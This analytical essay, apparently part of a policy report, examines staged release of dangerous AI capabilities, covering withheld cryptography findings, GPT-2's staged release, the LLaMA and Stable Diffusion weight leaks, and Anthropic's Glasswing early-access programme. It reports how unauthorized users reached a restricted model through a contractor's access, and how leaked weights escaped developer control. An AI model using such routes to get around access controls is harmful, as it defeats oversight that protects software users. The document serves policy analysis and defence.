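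Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries, presumably because a rival could use a timeline to estimate how much work to expect. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

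The statement does not mention a pause in research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every lab complied. The NSA is reportedly considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

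### Replacing the old systems

Long before these findings, the threat from quantum computers had led governments and companies to begin moving to post-quantum cryptography, so they already had replacements and deadlines. The deadlines are far apart, however. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for the US government and Google.

| Who has to replace it | Target | Time left in December 2026 |
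|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, earlier for critical systems | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029, set before the December warning | 2 to 3 years |
| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 | 3 to 4 years |
| Owners of devices that cannot be updated | When they replace the hardware | Possibly the device's remaining life |

The last row concerns the cryptography a device uses to check that its basic software is genuine. NSA (2026) warns that this cryptography can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but that requirement does not protect equipment already in service.

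Attackers can also record encrypted data today and decrypt it later. According to NSA's release, adversaries are already recording it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether data is at risk. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years until the owner has replaced the old system, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break it. The last message under the old system is sent after *y* years and must stay secret for another *x* years, so if *x* + *y* is larger than *z*, an attacker will be able to read some of the data while it must still be secret.

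For example, an agency that finishes in four years and holds medical records that must stay private for ten has an *x* + *y* of 14. An attack that becomes practical in eight years would expose records sent before the agency finished, even though it finished four years before the attack. Replacing the system does not protect messages an adversary has already recorded. For digital signatures, *x* is usually close to zero because a forged signature does harm only while somebody still accepts the old scheme, so the agency would be safe in that case.

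Nobody outside the labs can estimate *z* with any confidence. It includes the time a rival needs to find the weakness and the time it then needs to make an attack practical. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. Neither figure measures cryptography research, but two companies separately found weaknesses within the same few months, which makes a long monopoly unlikely. In their statement, the companies did not specify whether they found the same weaknesses. Making an attack practical could take much longer, particularly if it needs an enormous amount of computing.

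If a rival needs six months to find the weakness and another six to use it, secrecy protects Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems but stops working years before the federal deadline. Secrecy would protect the federal agencies until 2030 only if the two steps together took about four years. Withholding the method is still worthwhile, but most of the benefit has to come from finishing the replacement sooner.

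An organisation can replace a cryptographic system without knowing what is wrong with it, so the companies and the government could encourage replacement without publishing the method. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption after the official warning on 2 December, according to Geo News. In the H5N1 case, a warning without the details would have given surveillance officers very little to act on.

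A warning without details still tells other researchers that there is something to find, which makes the search more attractive. It can also cause alarm over a claim that outsiders cannot check. The value of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because the finder can send anyone the code to run. A subtler improvement may need a computer-checked proof and an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. The companies cannot publish such code or proofs while they keep the method secret. The NSA's endorsement provides some assurance, at least to organisations that trust the NSA.

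### Should the research stop too?

Shafi Goldwasser accepts secrecy about particular findings but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and the article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She considers responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a weakness and protect systems in use. But she argues that confidence in a cryptographic system comes from failed attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI labs. If American researchers stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries may still find them, and defenders will learn of them later.

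The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. This is a serious argument for a pause, since results can't be stolen before they exist.

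The disagreement depends largely on how far behind the rivals are. If they would need years to find the same weaknesses, theft could save them years, and a pause would remove a real danger. If they would need 90 days, theft saves them at most 90 days, while a pause uses up the defenders' lead. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, which would be about two thirds of a 90-day lead. That comparison is rough, because the models keep improving during the pause and the work may go faster when it resumes. Still, if China is only three months behind, the case for a long pause is rather weak.

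On 30 November, Anthropic published findings about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main standards in the move to post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser explains that the new attack would need quantum computers and resources far beyond anything available, and that it does not improve on known attacks with ordinary computers. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run." Learning this now is much better than learning it after governments have installed the standards everywhere. Willison (2026) quotes Green making a similar point in July, that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers than during the move to new ones.

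A pause on attacking old systems would therefore do less damage than one that also covered the new standards. But the two kinds of work may be hard to separate, since the same model and the same researchers can do both. Clearances would also be a problem, because AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-Americans could lose access to their own work. The H5N1 proposal had the same weakness, because the US government could not easily give the details to everyone who could make the best use of them.

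### A finding and a model

A mathematical finding may fit in a few pages. Anyone who obtains those pages has all of it, and the owner cannot monitor how they use it, limit how often they use it or withdraw it. In the terms used for AI models, the first extraction immediately produces a usable copy. If a model stays on its developer's computers, an outsider has to query, copy or steal it, which usually takes longer and gives the developer some chance of noticing.

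Publishing a finding does not always enable readers to use it. Readers of the H5N1 papers would still have needed a suitable laboratory and years of training to make the virus. Someone with code that breaks a cipher may need only a computer to use it. But if the attack takes more computing power than a criminal group can afford, governments will be able to use it long before criminals can.

Advance notice of a finding also helps defenders with only one problem, whereas early access to a model can help them with many, including some that nobody had thought of when the stage began. An attack on a weak cipher becomes useless once everyone has replaced the cipher and the old messages no longer matter. The model that found the attack can still be used to look for other weaknesses, including in the replacement.

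Keeping a finding secret also depends on who can use the models. A customer who asks a sufficiently capable model to look for weaknesses in a common cipher might get the withheld result without seeing the original notes, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their models as well as withholding the findings. Those safeguards apply only to their own models. Once another developer releases the weights of a model that can do the same work, anyone who asks it the right question and can pay for the computing can find the result.

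## Model weights released in steps, from GPT-2 to LLaMA

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights has all of them, as with a secret mathematical finding. Developers have nevertheless tried to release weights in steps. The best-documented attempts involved GPT-2 (2019), Stable Diffusion (2022) and LLaMA (2023). These models were far weaker than those of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how much harm a release could do today, but a better guide to how long a developer can keep control of a file that other people want.

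### The four GPT-2 releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version with 8% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model).

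OpenAI hoped to limit how many organisations reproduced the full model at first, and to give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences. In February it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
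| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

The last GPT-2 release came on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It later revised these figures, and both sets are still in use.

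### What OpenAI did between releases

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest models with outside partners. It eventually had four: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some partners received the model itself, while others could use a secure interface to generate text. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the contract, a partner could not pass the model on, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it.

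The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested whether people believed the model's news stories. They had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the most readable results. Readers found the stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% for the two largest models, which was statistically similar to the real article. In a second study, a program picked the stories instead, and readers rated the three models' credibility, in order of size, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. This is a good example of learning from one stage before taking the next, but the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the model that OpenAI had already published in August.

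To study extremist propaganda, the Middlebury group *fine-tuned* GPT-2, or trained it further, on a small set of white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. The resulting models mostly produced text that fitted the ideology, so a group with some technical skill could have used GPT-2 to generate propaganda.

OpenAI also worked on detecting GPT-2's output. A simple classifier correctly identified text 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest when the models' word choice was unrestricted. Guessing would score 50% in both cases. By November, a detector based on another language model, RoBERTa, recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy.

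OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If a website received a million articles, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine-written ones and wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. Fine-tuning the model also made its text harder to detect, and anyone planning serious misuse would probably have fine-tuned it.

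OpenAI may have helped defenders most by publishing the sample texts in May. A detector trained on a large model's text also works well on text from smaller models, but the reverse is not true. Detectors trained only on text from the small public models would have failed on the full model's text. The samples gave researchers nearly six months to work on that text before OpenAI published the full model's weights.

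Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, mostly without much technical understanding, but no working tools or large-scale misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring would not reveal what a government or a skilled criminal group was doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

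### Copies before the full release

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a computer science student at the Technical University of Munich, made one of the earliest public attempts. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which Leahy wrote under the name ConnorJL, describes about 200 hours of work, 600 to 800 euros of expenses and a week of training on powerful hardware that Google lent for free. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason not to.

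Leahy then talked to researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere and decided against it. The argument that persuaded Leahy was mostly about later models. Someone would eventually build a truly dangerous one, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns and waiting.

The copy also turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* compares the two models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). GPT-2 scored 18.67 on one standard test and 8.63 on another, while Leahy's model scored 43.79 and 109.47. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest model OpenAI had released. It had the right number of parameters and was trained on at least as much hardware, but small differences in the training set-up had made it perform badly. Publishing it would still have given others a starting point, and Leahy thought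 the faults were easy to fix.

Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests, and they put the weights online.

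OpenAI's staging kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months rather than nine, because anyone could download the Brown version during the last ten weeks. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### Did the nine months change anything?

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the early reaction to the decision among academics who worked on language as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

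Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, made the more substantial criticism that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI's results partly contradict this, since its detector built on RoBERTa, a model it was not withholding, did better than one built on a GPT-2 model of equal capacity. But researchers needed the full model's weights to test how well a detector coped with a fine-tuned version of it, and until August only OpenAI's partners had any chance of getting them.

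Withholding the model also encouraged people to copy it. Gokaslan and colleagues give the missing release as their reason for building a replica.

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it said it could not know about every threat. The delay might deserve some credit for that, but if it had been holding back a wave of misuse, some of it should have appeared after August, when the public had both the 774-million-parameter model and the Brown replica. OpenAI found no sign of it in the following weeks. The misuse OpenAI had predicted became common only later, with better models that were much easier to use.

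The nine months probably did not change which side was ready first. Attackers were not ready to do serious damage, and defenders did not finish a reliable detector. OpenAI did learn how convincing its models were, how to write a sharing agreement and how slowly such negotiations go. Other developers also adopted the practice, including the Allen Institute for AI, which released Grover in steps. Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen told MIT Technology Review that staging the release of such an easily copied model was not useful, but that the precedent might be.

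### Two leaks

Solaiman recounts that the Stable Diffusion weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI began offering hosted access. Hosted access does not give users the weights, so someone must have obtained them another way.

The leak ended one stage of Stability AI's release early, but the company intended to give up control anyway and officially released the weights in August 2022. The misuse that followed is therefore evidence more about open weights in general than about the leak. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how little the safeguards achieved. Users could easily switch off the filter for sexual images, and Stability AI had no practical way to enforce its terms of use. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let people adapt the model to a particular person with three to five photographs. Within months, communities had formed that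 produced sexual images of people without their consent.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, could also make photorealistic images, but OpenAI did not release the weights. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make such images of particular people. OpenAI had also removed sexual images from the training data, while Stability AI had used a weakly filtered collection, so the weights were not the only difference. Still, OpenAI could suspend abusive users and change its filters, which Stability AI could not do for copies on people's home computers.

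Meta lost control of LLaMA even faster. It announced the language model in late February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. CyberScoop reports that Meta approved applicants case by case. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes an engineer who found that the leaked files matched Meta's official ones.

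Anyone in the AI research community could apply for access to the weights, though The Verge does not say how many people had them. In June, two US senators complained that Meta's vetting appeared minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). Meta would not discuss where the leak came from, but it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

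LLaMA was harder to misuse than Stable Diffusion because it was a raw model, not yet trained to hold a conversation, and its largest version needed hardware that few people owned. However, the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single professional graphics processor, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour, and Meta reported that it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had pointed out that no documented cases had followed earlier predictions of this kind. Meta kept sharing its models, and Fortune (2023) reported within days that the company would continue its open research.

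### Why a leak of weights ends every later stage

Each stage of a release depends on the developer controlling the file. Someone who has the complete weights can ignore any limit the developer sets on the model's size, who can use it or what they can do with it, and can also make perfect copies for others at almost no cost. To undo a leak, the developer would have to find and delete every copy.

A leak also saves attackers the time they would have spent building a copy. In the earlier example with the software maintainers, a rival needed 75 days after public release to distil the model, and criminals needed another 14 to attack. If the weights leak on day 7 of early access, the criminals can attack on day 21. By then the maintainers have found their flaws but have not finished their first round of patches, and their users will not be safe until at least day 100.

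Staging by size offers some protection, because a leaked small model does not contain the large one. OpenAI's partners had access to the full GPT-2 for months without a known leak, but there were only four partners and not all had the weights. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that each additional partner makes a premature release more likely, through hacking or a leak.

To estimate how quickly that risk grows, suppose each holder of the weights independently has a 0.1% chance per week of leaking them. With *n* holders, leaks occur at a rate of *λ* = 0.001*n* per week. A stage planned to last *T* weeks then has an e^(−*λT*) chance of ending without a leak. If a leak ends the stage early, its average length is (1 − e^(−*λT*))/*λ* weeks.

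| Holders | Planned for 4 weeks: average length | Chance of no leak | Planned for 26 weeks: average length | Chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 weeks | 98% | 24.7 weeks | 90% |
| 100 | 3.3 weeks | 67% | 9.3 weeks | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 week | 2% | 1.0 week | Almost zero |

The developer gets almost all the time it plans for when only four holders have the file. If a thousand have it, extending the planned delay from 4 weeks to 26 adds only about three hours on average, because someone will usually have leaked the file long before the delay was due to end.

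The 0.1% figure is invented, and real holders vary in reliability. A developer can reduce the risk with careful vetting or a strict contract, and OpenAI's agreement gave its partners unlimited liability. But a thousand holders would each have to be 250 times as reliable as the four for the total risk to be the same. Solaiman considers restricted downloads unreliable because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot monitor this. Restricting downloads still makes access somewhat harder, but a developer should not base a schedule of several months on it.

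Developers can involve many outsiders more safely by letting them use the model without giving them the weights. Those that stage an open-weight release today can do this first and then publish the weights to everyone at once.

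## Early access for defenders to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview through its API or one of three cloud platforms, without giving them the weights. The public had to wait. Anthropic later published counts of the flaws it had found, reported and seen patched, which show much of what defenders did with their head start.

### What Anthropic announced

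Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at security work to its general ability in programming and reasoning. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reports that the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had patched the flaws in all three projects before Anthropic described them.

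Few outsiders could check such claims, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But the UK's AI Security Institute had access. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute judged the model a step up from earlier ones. A later version became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

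Anthropic withheld the model because attackers could use the same abilities, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first. The closed stage was therefore meant to give Anthropic time to build the safeguards and defenders time to fix their software.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits,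 after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

The head start began before the announcement. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, and Anthropic (2026) dates its own scans of open-source software to February.

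OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders different levels of access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast Anthropic's small initial cohort with OpenAI's preference for wider distribution and safeguards that vary by user, which OpenAI calls "controlled acceleration". A wider programme reaches more defenders in the same time, but also gives an attacker more accounts to steal or obtain by deception.

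### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

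Mozilla's results are the clearest success because they include the fixes. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. It announced the result on 21 April, two weeks after the public learned that Mythos Preview existed.

Anthropic's update does not give the total number of flaws that the other partners had confirmed or patched. Anthropic explains that details could endanger users who had not yet installed a fix, which is a good reason to withhold descriptions of individual flaws but a weaker reason to withhold totals.

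Indirect evidence suggests that the partners fixed many flaws. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, and Microsoft said its monthly patch counts would keep growing for some time. According to Epoch AI, 21 major organisations, including several Glasswing partners, published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch notes that other AI models or greater interest in finding bugs, rather than Project Glasswing, may explain some of the increase.

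### Why patching fell behind

The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects and hired six security firms to check the results. Its public dashboard shows how many flaws have reached each step. The table compares the dashboard's first edition with the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
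|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The November figures also include findings by other Claude models. The reported flaws include 1,129 in the May column and 3,225 in the November column that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

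Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about 3. At that rate, maintainers would have needed almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic had stopped reporting in November. The actual time would probably be shorter, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and decide that others are not worth fixing.

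Maintainers had patched a somewhat larger share of the more serious flaws. In May, the model rated 6,202 of its candidate flaws as high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these, confirmed 1,587 as real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%.

A reviewer first has to reproduce each candidate flaw, judge its severity, check whether somebody has already fixed it, and write a report. Then the maintainer, often a volunteer, has to write a patch and test that it breaks nothing else. Skipping the tests is dangerous. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and that some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

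Faster discovery helps only when maintainers have run out of known flaws to fix. For example, a volunteer project that can patch two flaws a week would need 30 weeks to patch 60, whether a model found them in a day or an hour.

Maintainers also can't take the model's judgment on trust. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compares the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings, only one of which was a vulnerability. The overall record is better, since reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they had checked by November, but this figure includes duplicates and real bugs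 that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

Organisations that own their code can patch it much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable but publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the faster pace largely to these companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process. Mozilla could likewise check and repair its browser without waiting for anyone else.

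The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, regardless of how many devices still run the old version. One such flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote on 8 June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy". He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. In May, Anthropic had given three explanations for the low number of patches: most of the flaws were still within the 90 days that its policy gives maintainers, its count missed some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them, and the maintainers were overloaded.

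The first explanation has become less convincing. The 90 days had run out by 20 August for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November fixed flaws from that group, about 60% of the group would still have no known patch. Duplicate reports make the true share uncertain, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that the company later removed many of them from its totals. Still, overload now looks like the main reason.

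Anthropic has tried to make its claims checkable without exposing users to attack. For each finding, it publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the full report. When it later releases the report, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, the hash shows only that Anthropic had written something, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the flaw is real or serious.

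The record has also had gaps. On 9 June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Anthropic did not update the list until late August, and it then showed 202 fixed findings while the dashboard showed 421. For 18 of the published findings, a patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, so somebody else had probably found it first. This is a drawback of the long review queue, since an attacker may find a flaw while it waits.

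### Did the closed stage hold?

The outsiders who reached the model on the day of its announcement belonged to a private Discord group that looks for information about unreleased models. They used one member's access as a contractor and guessed where to find the model online from details of Anthropic's practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor. This account comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and on documents.

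The unauthorized users used the model regularly for at least two weeks. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used it only for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Fortune that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and he concluded that China must already have got in. No public evidence supports that conclusion. However, the group is known because somebody talked to a journalist, and a foreign intelligence service would have had every reason to keep quiet. The absence of other reports therefore does little to rule out a more dangerous intruder.

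Access control failed immediately, but the closed stage mostly achieved its purpose. Nobody is known to have copied the weights or carried out an attack with the model during those weeks. Anthropic could also cut off the intruders once it had identified them, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak. But it is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the intruders before Bloomberg asked.

### Who gets the head start

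The initial members were mostly large US companies with strong security teams. Hospitals, water utilities and small software firms did not get the same chance to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic argues that its partners maintain software used by billions of people, so a fix by one of them protects many organisations without access to the model. This argument has some merit. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a Mandiant finding that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in networking devices, where one manufacturer's patch can protect thousands of customers. However, such patches don't help a hospital if the weakness is in software written only for that hospital.

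Another objection is that a private company decided whose software to protect first and will earn money from the access it controls. Anthropic discussed the model's capabilities with the US government and has suggested that an independent body could eventually run such work. Its criteria are at least partly public. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Setting priorities by the number of people at risk is sensible, but Anthropic makes the estimates itself. A government would be more accountable to its own citizens for its choices, but those choices might leave everyone else worse off. Someone has to choose while access is scarce, and having at least two developers with separate programmes reduces the damage if one chooses badly.

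Restriction also delayed benefits unrelated to security. Scientists and programmers who could have used a better general-purpose model had to wait until 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, for a public version. That is a minor harm if the delay prevented serious attacks. Security professionals outside the programme waited longer, because the public version did not help with their work. Anthropic tried to help them by offering a code-scanning product based on its public models, sharing the partners' tools with qualifying customers, and relaxing some safeguards for verified professionals.

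In *Beyond Glasswing*, published by Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the debate focuses too much on *managing* access (deciding who may use a model) and too little on *promoting* it (making sure that defenders can do something useful with it). They had proposed small coalitions of this kind in May 2025, but they say neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection where it is most needed.

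They want governments to lead that effort, because weakly defended organisations are a small and fragmented market that security companies have little reason to serve. Governments could first help firms that already protect many customers, or services such as power and water, where an attack would have serious consequences. National laboratories could provide replicas of industrial control systems so that developers can test tools without shutting down a real plant. Engineers could then work inside organisations that lack their own experts. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

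The patching figures support this argument, since the open-source projects had too few people to deal with all the findings. But Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that a hospital cannot quickly build the skills to supervise a new tool and that training specialists may take years. A closed stage lasts weeks or months, so most of this work would have to start before a developer announces a dangerous model.

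Anthropic responded to some of these objections on 2 June by inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies. Each had to meet security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic also said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. This was a clear improvement, but with about 200 members the programme was still tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will need such tools. The expansion also came late, because the public could already use a comparable model.

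### When similar models reached the public

That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About three weeks after the Mythos announcement, AISI found that it was about as skilled at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. It was generally available by 13 May, as Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. Glasswing members had at most about five weeks after the announcement before the public could use a model of similar ability, though OpenAI's safeguards limited what people could do with it. On 2 June, Anthropic was still predicting that many other companies would have such models within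 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic released its own public model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. It passes cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, so they kept an advantage over people who could not get past those safeguards.

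On the day of that release, more than 21,000 of the 23,019 candidates in open-source software had not reached a maintainer. Some were certainly false alarms or too minor to matter. Of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported, about 1,500 had no known patch at the last count. Garrity calculated that the whole list would take about 2.4 years to process at the pace of the first two months.

This backlog has not led to a visible wave of attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) traced 126 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's findings by late July and found confirmed attacks on only one, in the publishing software Ghost. Across all software, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of the previous two years. These numbers are somewhat reassuring, but they exclude undetected attacks and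 flaws known only to attackers.

In October, Anthropic replaced the closed group with a programme of three access levels for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The temporary stage has become a lasting form of structured access, in which vetted defenders can use abilities that Anthropic blocks for everyone else.

Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws before GPT-5.5 was widely available, so a few weeks were enough for an organisation with its own code and the staff to repair it. A longer closed stage would have helped the open-source projects much less. At the average rate between May and November, another month would have produced about 100 more patches and left thousands of reported flaws unpatched.

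## Two mathematical models of early access for defenders

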